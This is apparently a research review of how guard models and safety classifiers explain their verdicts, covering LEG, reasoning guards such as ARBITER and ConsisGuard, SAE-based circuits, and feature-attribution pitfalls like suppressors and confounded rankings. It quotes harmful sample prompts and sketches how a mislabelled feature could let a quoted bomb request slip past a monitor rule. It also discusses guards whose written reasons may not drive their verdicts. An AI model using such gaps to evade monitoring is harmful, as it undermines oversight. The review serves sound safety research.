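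One example is the prompt "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data". GPT-4o-mini called it unsafe both times, even when the question presupposed that the prompt was safe. It listed "hack into" and "steal personal data" in the first answer, and "hack", "steal personal data" and "account" in the second. The training labels keep only the overlap, "hack" and "steal personal data", and count all other words as safe. If either answer contradicts the dataset's label for a prompt, LEG gets no word labels for that prompt and learns only the verdict. This happened for about a third of the prompts in AEGIS2.0 and WildGuardMix, and for 14% of those in ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to chatbots.

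The double question filters out unreliable labels, but also the prompts that were hard for GPT-4o-mini to judge. A human reviewer would presumably most want an explanation for those prompts.

### What a word score of 79.6 measures

On AEGIS2.0, the words that the 304-million-parameter LEG highlights have an F1 score of 79.6 against the generated labels, compared with 45.9 for SHAP and 31.7 for LIME. Islam and Surdeanu take this as a sign that explanation methods applied after training are less effective.

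The comparison favors LEG, because LEG trained on labels from the same source, while SHAP and LIME used them only to set the cut-off above which a word counts as unsafe. SHAP and LIME also explained a different classifier, one with the same encoder but no word layer. More importantly, the score measures agreement with GPT-4o-mini, which is at best a proxy for plausibility and does not measure faithfulness.

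A faithful explanation can score very badly on this measure. The invented classifier A from the start of this report flagged "How to kill a computer process?" mainly because of "how to". Suppose it flags "How to kill my neighbour" for the same reason. SHAP would correctly give most of the credit to "how to", but GPT-4o-mini would presumably mark "kill", so SHAP would score close to zero despite describing the classifier accurately. A program that always highlighted "kill" would get a perfect score without using the classifier. SHAP's low score may therefore be partly due to the classifier relying on words that GPT-4o-mini would not pick.

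LEG's explanations match a human expert's marks less closely than they match the generated labels. On the 50 prompts per dataset that the expert marked, the large LEG scored 66.1 for AEGIS2.0, 58.4 for WildGuardMix and 50.4 for ToxicChat. GPT-4o-mini, which supplied LEG's training labels, scored 53.3, 54.9 and 51.0 when Islam and Surdeanu asked it for the unsafe words, so LEG did better on the first two datasets and nearly as well on the third. They found that most disagreements between the expert's marks and the generated labels were about where a phrase ends. For example, the expert might mark "kill someone" where GPT-4o-mini marked only "kill". Because only one expert marked the prompts, we can't tell how closely two people would have agreed.

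### Does the verdict depend on the highlighted words?

LEG's verdict doesn't pass through its word layer. If $h_i$ is the encoder's vector for token $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its weight in the pooled average, the score before squeezing is

$$z = b + \sum_i \alpha_i\,(w \cdot h_i)$$

where $w$ holds the weights of the verdict layer. Each token therefore has an exact share in the verdict, $\alpha_i\,(w \cdot h_i)$. The word layer reads the same vectors with weights of its own, $u$, and marks a token as unsafe if $u \cdot h_i$ is large enough. Training encourages both layers to fit their labels, but nothing in the design forces the tokens with the largest shares to be the ones that LEG highlights. (Even the exact shares would not settle which input words mattered, because the encoder mixes the whole prompt into each vector. The vector for "kill" changes if "a computer process" follows.)

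Whether the two go together is thus a question for experiment. In the masking test, which hides the words that LEG marked as unsafe, the large version had these F1 scores when trained and tested on the same dataset:

| Dataset | Full prompt | One word masked | Two words masked | Three words masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 87.8 | 66.1 | 50.3 | 37.8 |
| ToxicChat | 79.8 | 70.9 | 63.2 | 56.8 |
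| WildGuardMix | 88.0 | 83.9 | 80.2 | 77.7 |

The drop on AEGIS2.0 is large, but on WildGuardMix the classifier lost only ten points after three words were removed. That dataset's dangerous prompts may contain many more than three clues, or the verdict may depend partly on words that LEG does not highlight. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. Without a control that removes random words, we also don't know how much of each drop comes from damaging the prompt.

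### Did learning to highlight improve the verdicts?

A classifier that has to locate the danger might learn to rely less on shortcuts. Islam and Surdeanu tested a similar idea by training the same encoders with and without the word layer, then running both versions on XSTest, the collection of harmless prompts with violent words. The table gives the percentage of prompts each version wrongly flagged.

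| Training data | Parameters | Verdict only | Verdict and words |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 86 million | 38.8 | 40.0 |
| AEGIS2.0 | 304 million | 33.6 | 22.0 |
| WildGuardMix | 86 million | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| WildGuardMix | 304 million | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| ToxicChat | 86 million | 12.4 | 6.8 |
| ToxicChat | 304 million | 12.4 | 11.2 |

Learning the words reduced false alarms in four of the six pairs, sometimes by a lot, but the choice of training data mattered much more. Every classifier in the table that was trained on WildGuardMix, with or without a word layer, flagged fewer harmless prompts than the best one trained on AEGIS2.0.

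One detail of LEG's training may even work against the benefit. For each token, Islam and Surdeanu compute how one-sided its use is in the training data:

$$\delta = \frac{|c_{\text{safe}} - c_{\text{unsafe}}|}{c_{\text{safe}} + c_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

LEG's penalty for a mistake on a token depends on $\delta$, which is calculated from how often the token appears in safe and in unsafe contexts. If "kill" occurs 90 times in unsafe contexts and 10 times in safe ones, $\delta$ is 0.8 (ignoring a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). A bad mistake on "kill" in "How to kill someone?" then receives up to 1.8 times the normal penalty, while a mistake on "kill" in the question about a computer process receives only the normal one. LEG therefore penalizes missing a token's usual meaning more than missing the exception. With this term and the related weighting, LEG did better in 22 of 36 comparisons,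 so the overall effect on accuracy seems to be small and mostly positive.

### Reasons that hardly change the verdict

Guard models that write out their reasons give readers much more text than methods that highlight a few words. GuardReasoner, a family of open models, writes step-by-step reasoning before giving a verdict. If the verdict depends on the reasoning, changing the reasoning should sometimes change the verdict.

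Na had a guard that writes out its reasoning do so several times for the same input, then took a majority vote. This changed the verdict on 5.08% of inputs. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, which is also by Na and so not independent confirmation, GuardReasoner-VL reasoned about each input five times. Two passages of reasoning about the same input led to different verdicts in 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases. The length of the reasoning had almost no correlation with whether the verdict was right (−0.03). Na concludes that the reasoning largely justifies a decision the guard has already made.

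The experiments show that the random variation between one passage and the next rarely changes the verdict. The verdict may still depend on the reasoning, because all the passages come from the same model reading the same prompt and so probably reach the same conclusion. A hypothetical guard whose verdict always follows its reasoning could produce the same results. If it writes the less usual conclusion for each prompt with probability $p$, two fresh passages disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. This gives the 2.5% disagreement measured on text when $p$ is about 1.3%, and the 7.8% measured on images when $p$ is about 4.1%.

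Na defines the key quantity as the chance that the guard's verdict after reasoning differs from the one it would have given without reasoning. Measuring this requires making the guard answer immediately and counting how often that answer differs from its reasoned verdict. Comparing reasoned verdicts with each other doesn't measure it. A stronger test would give the guard a passage that argues for the opposite conclusion and check whether the verdict changes to match.

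One of Na's two further arguments is that the guard derives its reasoning from the prompt, so the reasoning can't contain new information about the right verdict. Na concedes that it could still make the verdict easier to compute. The hidden layers of any neural network are useful in this way, though they also add no information about the input.

The other argument rests on a probe that Na trained to predict the verdict from the guard's hidden state at the end of the reasoning, then applied to earlier states. Its average confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 both early and late. This fits an early decision, but the probe may be measuring how harmful the prompt looks, which would stay the same whatever role the reasoning played. The average could also stay flat if confidence rose in some cases and fell in others.

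One sign that the text before the verdict may matter is that 99.8% of GuardReasoner-VL's probabilities for the final verdict are practically zero or one. A guard that copies its verdict from the last sentence of its reasoning would produce such probabilities, but so would a guard that was certain from the beginning.

### What the reasons cost

Extreme scores leave almost no room for adjusting a threshold, and they don't show a reviewer which verdicts were close. Na set the thresholds of two guards so that each flagged 1% of harmless inputs. One guard, an encoder that returns only labels, caught 44.8% of the harmful inputs, while the reasoning guard caught 10.1%.

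Better verdicts overall didn't make up for this: the same Llama model had an average F1 of 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without it.

A guard that writes no reasons can still give users grounds to trust it if its confidence indicates when it is likely to be right. The guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* returns only a probability. Its error rate falls from 17.2% to 5.5% when it leaves out the half of cases in which it is least confident. A moderator can use the probability to decide which flags to check, but it doesn't explain why the guard raised them.

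Na grants that an auditor may want readable reasons even when they don't affect the verdict. The auditor can still check a written reason against the policy as an argument about the content. But the reason is useful evidence about the guard's future verdicts only if it affects those verdicts.

### Training the reasons to match

A guard's stated reasons sometimes contradict its verdict. It may describe a harmful intention and then label the prompt safe, or identify no harm and block the prompt anyway. In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) train a guard to avoid both errors. They require the reasons to apply a written safety policy correctly and the verdict to follow from those reasons.

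They first prompt a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, with the policy, an input and the correct verdict, and have it write the reasons for that verdict. A judge model then scores each example from 1 to 10 on both parts of the requirement. They train the guard only on examples with high combined scores.

Wang and colleagues next look inside the guard for the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that affect its written reasons and those that affect its verdict. They sum the average outputs of each group into a vector, then train the guard to keep the two vectors, and the difference between them, close to those from highly consistent examples. In a control, the same training on an equal number of randomly chosen heads helped less.

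| Training of the 7-billion-parameter guard | F1 on prompts | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9 | 8.02 |
| Internal alignment without the filtered reasons | 75.9 | 9.13 |
| Filtered reasons without internal alignment | 81.1 | 9.11 |
| Both | 81.6 | 9.39 |

The second and third rows have nearly the same consistency but differ by five points in F1, so a guard can be consistent and still be wrong. Preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse outputs, scored higher than ConsisGuard on consistency (9.65 against 9.36) but lower on F1 (80.7 against 81.6). The consistency scores are also noisy. The untrained model gets 8.02 for consistency on prompts in one comparison and 8.39 in another, with an identical F1. That 0.37-point difference is larger than the 0.28 points that the internal alignment adds in the table.

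A contradiction between a guard's reasons and its verdict proves that the verdict did not follow from the stated reasons. Agreement proves much less, because a guard that produced its verdict first and then wrote a perfect justification would also get ten out of ten from the judge. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training examples this way, with the verdict already given. The internal alignment is meant to address this problem, but Wang and colleagues support it partly by showing that the distance between the vectors shrinks, which is what they trained the guard to achieve.

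The consistency score may be more useful as a warning. When Wang and colleagues grouped the guard's outputs by consistency, the less consistent groups had lower F1 scores, so a moderator could send those cases to a person. But some of this pattern may come from the judge, since a judge that sees the policy and the input can notice a wrong verdict as well as a poor argument.

### Arguing both sides

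In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) object to training on reasons written by a model that had already seen the answer. Their eight-billion-parameter guard, ARBITER, writes the best case that a prompt is safe and the best case that it is unsafe, using 24 tokens for each. It weighs the two cases in up to 40 tokens, chooses one, and returns a label with the phrases that made the prompt unsafe. The untrained version of the same model wrote the arguments for the training data without seeing the correct labels.

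Two people read the reasoning for 200 AEGIS2.0 prompts, half of them safe and half unsafe. The deliberation matched the final label in about 85% of cases and the correct label in about 80%. On the whole of AEGIS2.0, this version of ARBITER wrongly flags 13.5% of safe prompts and misses 14.0% of unsafe ones, so about 86% of its labels should be right in a balanced sample like this one. When the label and the deliberation disagree, the label is therefore probably right more often. This is good for safety, but it means that in roughly one case in seven a reviewer reads an argument that does not support the guard's label. In some of these cases, the deliberation may have used up its 40 tokens before reaching a conclusion.

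ARBITER's training may contribute to the mismatch. In the training examples, the winner is taken from the correct label, even if the untrained model's deliberation reached a different conclusion. Those conflicting examples teach ARBITER to name a winner that contradicts its deliberation. The training objective also gives the reasoning a tenth of the weight of the label. However, a separate term rewards deliberations that resemble the winning side's case, which encourages some agreement between the deliberation and the winner.

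Islam and colleagues report better verdicts than earlier guards in most comparisons, but their experiments raise doubts about whether the reasoning is responsible. Under ordinary training, adding reasoning lowered the F1 of the verdicts in 17 of 18 comparisons, which supports and extends Na's finding. With the new weighting, the full system beat the version without reasoning in eight of nine comparisons. But they did not train a guard with the new weighting and no reasoning, so the improvement may come from concentrating training on the label. Reasoning also makes ARBITER about ten times slower, at 0.66 seconds per prompt instead of 0.07.

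ARBITER learned to pick out evidence phrases from the labels that GPT-4o-mini generated for LEG, and it agrees with those labels about as well as LEG does (76.4 against 79.6 on AEGIS2.0, 78.1 against 75.8 on WildGuardMix). It writes the phrases after its verdict, so writing them can't have influenced the verdict, but the same words appear in the prompt and may well have influenced it there. To test this, Islam and colleagues take dangerous prompts that ARBITER correctly flagged, delete the first phrase, then the first two, the first three and finally all of them, and measure how far the probability of "unsafe" falls compared with the intact prompt. They report that the verdicts do rely on the phrases.

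The short list of phrases is easier to check than the longer argument because a reviewer who doubts a phrase can delete it and run the guard again. There is no equally simple way to test one step of an argument that the guard wrote.

ARBITER explains more than LEG, but it also raised more false alarms on XSTest. When both were trained on WildGuardMix, ARBITER flagged 4.8% of the harmless prompts, three times as many as the large version of LEG. ARBITER's overall F1 was still higher, at 95.6 against 92.9, so it must have caught more of the dangerous prompts.

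### Rules that people can read

If a classifier is a short enough rule, the rule is also its explanation. GateWatch builds its classifier as a Boolean circuit that combines SAE features with AND, OR and NOT. Its circuits use 3.8 features on average and reach 80.49% accuracy, compared with 81.66% for a probe on all the SAE features.

A developer would normally compare the circuit with the best classifier available, which may be a probe on raw activations, so the loss could be larger than 1.2 points. The difference depends on the model. On Fomin's smaller Llama model, the SAE probe trailed the raw one by about eight points, so most of the loss would come from switching to the SAE probe, not from simplifying it into a circuit.

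Four on/off features have only 16 combinations, so a reviewer can go through all of them and see which ones raise a flag. This makes the rule easier to read than a weighted sum of 131,072 features, which nobody could check that way. The rule is also a faithful explanation at this level, because it is the computation the classifier performs.

However, the reviewer relies on the features' labels, which may not match what activates the features in the circuit. Suppose a sensible-looking rule flags a prompt if "explosives" and "request for instructions" are on and "fiction" is off, but the feature labelled "fiction" actually responds to quotation marks, which are common in stories. Anyone could then get a request for bomb-making instructions past the rule by putting it in quotation marks, and a reviewer could study all eight combinations of the three features without noticing.

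Labels do go wrong in this way. The "non-English text" feature, for example, was active on Fomin's English jailbreak. A circuit also has to treat a feature as on above some cut-off. If the cut-off is low, many of the inputs that turn the feature on will activate it only weakly and fit its label badly.

Small errors in the labels also add up. If each of four labels describes its feature correctly on 90% of prompts, and the errors are independent, a reader understands all four correctly on only 66% of prompts ($0.9^4$). The reader will often still predict the verdict correctly, since a mistake about one feature doesn't always change the outcome. But readers can wrongly believe they understand a short rule, a mistake they would be unlikely to make with a list of 4,096 weights.

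GAVEL also monitors a model's activations and expresses its checks as rules, so a reader of those rules again has to rely on the monitor really detecting each concept they name. The fixed rules in NEXUS, which monitors agents' plans, have less of this problem because engineers defined their inputs, such as whether a plan contains an irreversible step. A reviewer can look up what a term means and check it against the plan, but the inputs cover only what the engineers thought to define.

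One way to measure how well reviewers understand a circuit is to show them its rule with the labels and ask which new prompts it will flag. Their predictions can be checked against the circuit's actual outputs, so nobody has to decide first which prompts are dangerous. If reviewers apply the logic correctly but still predict badly, the labels are at fault, and the prompts they got wrong show which features need a closer look.

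## Does an important feature tell us what is dangerous?

An explanation can describe a classifier clearly and correctly and still be wrong about what is dangerous. A feature may lower the danger score because people already protect those who have it, or because the classifier uses it to remove noise from another feature. To tell these cases apart, an analyst has to know how the training data came about, and the classifier doesn't contain that information.

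### Asthma and the risk of dying of pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced rules that people could read, including one that said a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia patients, but in the data, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than the others. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that this pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk of dying below that of other patients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) gives this explanation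 more cautiously, reporting that the doctors thought it was probably the reason. They added that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and get help earlier.

The rule therefore described the past correctly, but the project planned to use it for a decision that would change the treatment. A doctor deciding whether to send an asthmatic patient home needs to know the risk of death at home, but the model had learned the risk under the care such patients usually received.

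The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to correct it, but couldn't tell what else might need correcting, so they chose logistic regression. That model had learned the same pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

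Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. It adds up one curve per feature and a few terms for pairs of features:

$$z = b + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

The model used only 46 features and ten pairs of features, so a doctor could look at every term. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly better than a random forest's 0.846. It again gave asthma a negative term. It also gave negative terms to chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care, but wanted to investigate before editing the terms.

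The readable model helped Caruana and colleagues find terms to check, but they needed medical knowledge to judge which ones were wrong for the planned use. In the same model, cancer raised the risk most for the youngest patients. This looks about as odd as the asthma term, but they accept it as a likely difference between childhood and adult cancers.

Repairing the model also takes medical knowledge. Setting the asthma term to zero treats asthma as harmless, which is still wrong if the doctors are right. An expert can change the term so that asthma raises the risk, but it is hard to estimate from the data by how much, because presumably few asthmatic patients went without the extra care. Caruana warns that removing the asthma variable doesn't solve the problem either. The pneumonia records also include wheezing, for example, which a retrained model could use as a stand-in for asthma. The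 repaired model might look worse in testing, because the asthmatic patients in the test data received the extra care too.

An insurer estimating how many patients will survive could leave the asthma term as it is, as Caruana points out. The insurer wants to predict deaths under the usual care, which is what the model learned to do.

Sometimes the label doesn't measure harm. For *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025), He, Li and colleagues had 2,164 people rate the risk they perceived in video clips of motorway driving, then trained a neural network to predict perceived risk from the vehicles' movements. According to SHAP, the network relied more on signs of conflict with other vehicles while perceived risk was rising, and more on signs of stability while it was falling. These results are useful for studying what makes a ride feel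 dangerous, but an engineer would need crash data to learn which manoeuvres cause crashes.

### A weight of −1 on a feature unrelated to danger

Asthma was statistically linked to survival, but a classifier can also give a large weight to a feature that has no link to the outcome. Such a feature, called a suppressor, improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) shows this with two sensors that record brain activity. The example applies equally to a probe that reads two activations of a language model.

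Suppose activation 1 is danger plus noise, and activation 2 is the same noise alone. Let the noise be technical vocabulary, which is equally common in dangerous and harmless prompts. There are then four kinds of prompt, which we can take to be equally frequent:

| Prompt | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Activation 1 minus activation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, plain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless, technical | 1 | 1 | 0 |
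| Dangerous, plain | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dangerous, technical | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Activation 1 can't separate a harmless technical prompt from a dangerous plain one, because its value is 1 for both. Subtracting activation 2 from it separates them perfectly, so the best linear rule has weights of 1 and −1. A reviewer who sees −1 next to "technical vocabulary" will probably conclude that technical prompts are safer, but in this data they are dangerous as often as plain ones.

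SHAP can be even more misleading here. When an analyst compares the dangerous plain prompt with the average of all four prompts and fills in missing features at random, activation 1 gets no credit because it has its average value of 1. Activation 2 is 0.5 below its average and has a weight of −1, so it gets 0.5. SHAP therefore attributes the whole rise in the score to the lack of technical vocabulary. If the analyst instead fills in missing features according to the correlation between the activations, each activation gets 0.25.

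In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) list LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations among the other methods that, like SHAP, credit suppressors. They add that simple, readable models have the same problem, including additive models like the one for pneumonia.

Ablation doesn't expose a suppressor either. If an engineer sets activation 2 to zero, the harmless technical prompt scores 1 and becomes a false alarm. The drop in accuracy correctly shows that the classifier needs activation 2, but it doesn't show that activation 2 by itself indicates danger. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows mathematically that two common tests of this kind, which remove or shuffle features, also assign importance to suppressors.

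A suppressor can even have the largest weight in the model. In another example from the 2013 paper, the first sensor correlates with the class at 0.83 and the second hardly at all (0.04). The best linear classifier reaches 0.92 by giving the second sensor twice the weight of the first.

Suppressors can easily arise in medical data. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model would correct each patient's blood pressure for age, so it would give age a weight even though age doesn't predict the disease.

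### Reading the covariance instead

To find out which features carry the signal, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues look at how each one varies with the classifier's output. For a single output $z$, they compute

$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, z)}{\mathrm{Var}(z)}$$

In the example, half the prompts score 1 and half score 0, so the variance of the score is 0.25. Activation 1 averages 1.5 in the high-scoring half and 0.5 in the low-scoring half, so its covariance with the score is 0.25. Activation 2 averages 0.5 in both halves, so its covariance with the score is 0. Dividing each covariance by the variance of the score gives 1 for activation 1 and 0 for activation 2.

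| Measure | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | −1 | How much does the score change if this activation rises by 1 and the other stays the same? |
| Covariance divided by variance | 1 | 0 | How much higher is this activation, on average, in prompts that score 1 point higher? |

An engineer needs the weight to predict what will happen if activation 2 fails or someone tampers with it, while a researcher needs the covariance to find which activations differ between high-scoring and low-scoring prompts.

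The covariance can't show what the classifier uses. Suppose a third activation is an exact copy of danger, but the classifier gives it a weight of 0. Removing it would not change the classifier's output, even though its covariance measure is 1.

The covariance also describes the classifier's score, which matches danger in this example only because the classifier is perfect. If a probe has learned to recognise datasets instead of attacks, features that identify those datasets will have a high covariance with its score. An analyst with trustworthy labels can avoid this by computing each feature's covariance with the labels, but the result describes the data rather than the classifier.

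### A crash ranking for policymakers

The difference between what predicts harm and what is dangerous matters most when someone wants to act on a ranking of features. In *RaX-Crash*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models on records of 20,000 New York collisions to predict whether a crash caused no injury, an injury or a death. They tested the models on the next 5,000 collisions.

| Model | Accuracy | Share of fatal crashes caught |
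|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees), rare outcomes weighted up | 78.3% | 7.7% |
| XGBoost, unweighted | 79.0% | 0% |
| Random forest, rare outcomes weighted up | 77.9% | 3.8% |
| Logistic regression | 73.4% | 0% |

These percentages would fit a test set with 26 fatal crashes, of which the best model caught two. With so few cases, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 25%. (Zhu and colleagues also mention a gain of 0.05 from a different training objective, but leave it out of their results tables and later call such methods future work.)

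They then used SHAP to rank the features of the weighted XGBoost model "for policy interpretation". The number of people involved came first, with an average contribution of 1.165, followed by the share of occupants thrown from the vehicle (1.110), the hour of the day (1.037), longitude (0.790), and the share of people using belts or helmets (0.763).

The ranking may well correctly describe what moved this model's scores. But it is weak evidence of what makes crashes fatal, because the model had barely learned to recognise fatal crashes. The ranking also averages over all the test crashes, and nobody died in about 99.5% of them.

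Other difficulties would remain even if the model caught every fatal crash. The hour of the day may stand for darkness, tiredness, alcohol or faster driving on empty roads, each of which calls for a different policy. Zhu and colleagues' feature groups include neither speed nor road layout, so a city can't learn from the ranking whether lower speed limits would help more than belt checks. Because the data contain only crashes, the ranking also can't show what would prevent a crash.

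The position of belts and helmets is a particularly poor guide to policy. A belt protects people partly by keeping them in the vehicle, and the model already includes how many were thrown out, so the belt feature adds less to its predictions. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) describes the general problem for brain recordings. If a stimulus affects one brain region, which then affects a second, a classifier that identifies the stimulus may not need the second region. Similarly, a real cause of death can look unimportant when the model also includes a step between that cause and the death.

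Zhu and colleagues also used two small language models to explain each crash and suggest one policy intervention. They checked each explanation against the three features with the highest SHAP values for that crash, and the better model's explanations included about two-thirds of those features. This agreement doesn't support the policy suggestions, because SHAP values don't show which interventions would save lives.

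The ranking can still help someone decide what to check. For instance, the model relies heavily on longitude, so it would need retraining before another city could use it, even though Zhu and colleagues describe their feature set as portable. The hour of the day also ranks high, which could give traffic researchers a reason to study how night and day crashes differ.

### Changing the record and changing the world

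Most explanation methods described so far change a feature in the input, or something inside the model, and measure how the score changes. A policy changes what the feature measures. Weichwald and colleagues use a standard definition of cause that concerns this second kind of change. Under this definition, $X$ is a cause of $Y$ if setting $X$ from outside changes the distribution of $Y$. The notation $P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X = x))$ means the distribution of $Y$ after someone sets $X$ to $x$. It can differ from $P(Y \mid X = x)$, the distribution of $Y$ in cases where $X$ happened to equal $x$.

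The pneumonia model estimated something close to $P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma})$, which was low. The doctor needs $P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}, \mathrm{do}(\text{send home}))$, which can't be recovered by inspecting the model. The same model predicted a lower risk for patients whose blood tests didn't include urea, probably because doctors don't usually order that test for people who look healthy. Deleting the urea result from a patient's record would therefore lower the predicted risk, but skipping the test wouldn't make the patient healthier.

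In the suppressor example, the score falls by 1 if an engineer raises activation 2 by 1 and leaves activation 1 alone, but it stays the same if someone rewrites the prompt in technical vocabulary, because both activations rise by 1. An attacker therefore couldn't get a dangerous prompt past this classifier by adding technical words, despite the weight of −1 on activation 2.

Covariance doesn't establish causes either, since a third factor can make two things vary together. Weichwald and colleagues conclude that a single model supports an unambiguous causal claim only when the experimenter assigns the stimulus at random and the model predicts the brain's response from the stimulus. Random assignment rules out the response causing the stimulus or something else causing both.

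Researchers often can't run such an experiment on danger. Caruana and colleagues note that randomising patients' care just to get better training data is usually unethical. The alternative is to combine existing records with explicit assumptions about what affects what, such as which signs of illness lead doctors to choose intensive care. Researchers can't get all of these assumptions from the records alone. *Explainable AI needs formalization* cites a proof that recommending changes to a person's circumstances to change a model's decision generally requires complete knowledge of the causal structure, which observational data can't provide. Even with that knowledge, the recommended change might alter only the model's output, without changing the real outcome.

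To find out whether stricter seat belt enforcement saves lives, New York could introduce it in randomly chosen districts first and compare deaths there with deaths elsewhere. It would have to count deaths rather than rely on the model's predictions, because the predicted severity would probably fall as soon as police recorded more people wearing belts, whether or not more of them survived.

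## Why do explanation methods disagree, and can theory say which is right?

Explanation methods often disagree about which features most affected a classifier's score in a given decision. Much of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, so more than one ranking can be correct. Theory can't determine which ranking a reviewer should want, but it does show that some common conclusions don't follow from an attribution.

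### Measuring disagreement

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the numbers directly, since LIME coefficients and Shapley values are on different scales. Instead, they compared the top features, their order and their signs.

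Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Suppose two methods explain why a monitor flagged an agent's plan. The first ranks five features of the plan in this order: irreversible step (+), length (+), cost (+), sensitive data (+), number of tools (−). The second ranks them as irreversible step (+), cost (−), sensitive data (+), length (+), number of tools (−). The first four measures below use the top three features, and the last two use all five.

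| Measure | What it counts | Value here | Average for random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that appear in both lists | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same position | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0.33 | 0.10 |
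| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the rankings | 0.70 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The measures are hard to interpret without the last column, which isn't from the study. For example, a feature agreement of 0.67 is only slightly higher than two random rankings of five features would get.

Krishna and colleagues applied six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the input) and gradient × input (which multiplies the gradient by the feature's value). Their models predicted credit risk, the topic of news sentences, the content of photographs, and defendants' risk scores on COMPAS, a tool that US courts use.

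On the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants. On the news sentences, rank agreement over the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. On the photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both scored whole regions of the image, shared 95% of their top features. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Random sampling probably did not cause these disagreements, because the researchers added samples until the explanations stopped changing much, and for COMPAS they computed the Shapley values exactly.

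Feature agreement on COMPAS should be judged against a minimum of 0.6, because the dataset has seven features and any two lists of five must share at least three. The low rank agreement on news sentences overstates the disagreement, since one extra word at the top of a list moves every other word down a place. Two 11-word lists can share ten words in the same order and still score zero.

Some pairs of methods disagreed consistently because they measure different quantities. Suppose a classifier's score rises by 0.007 for each character in a message and by 0.05 for each link, and a message has 100 characters and one link. The gradient ranks the link first, because one more link would raise the score by more than one more character would. Gradient × input ranks length first, because it multiplies each rate by the count, which gives 0.7 for the characters and 0.05 for the link. For a linear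 score like this, SmoothGrad gives the same result as the gradient, and Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero gives the same result as gradient × input. Krishna and colleagues found high agreement within these two pairs and low agreement between them. A reviewer who wants to know what one more link would do needs the gradient, while one who wants to know why this message scores higher than an empty one needs gradient × input or its equivalent.

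### How people chose between conflicting explanations

In a separate online study, 25 people from universities and companies looked at pairs of explanations for the COMPAS model. When they thought two explanations disagreed, they said which one they would rely on. They chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of such cases and gradient × input in 7%.

The participants' reasons for choosing an explanation had little to do with the model. About a third of the reasons concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently its paper had appeared. In another third, participants said that one explanation fitted their intuition better, and in 23% they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. People who choose by intuition favor plausible explanations, so if the classifier relies on something absurd, they will tend to reject the explanation that reveals it.

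Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses about everyday work described either arbitrary rules of thumb or no way to resolve a disagreement. That figure comes from only 14 people, of whom seven had personal rules, five had no answer and two suggested measuring fidelity. In the journal version (2024), they conclude simply that practitioners often use ad hoc heuristics.

### The same pattern in newer text classifiers

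The language model in that study was an LSTM, a design that text encoders have since largely replaced. Newer studies still find that explanation methods disagree, though methods that work in similar ways usually agree more.

*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) compares the top words from five methods using the Jaccard index, which is the number of words two lists share divided by the number of different words across both. SHAP and LIME, which both alter the text and rerun the classifier, averaged 0.31, which would be about five shared words for two lists of ten. SHAP and a method that multiplies attention weights by gradients averaged 0.19, or about three shared words.

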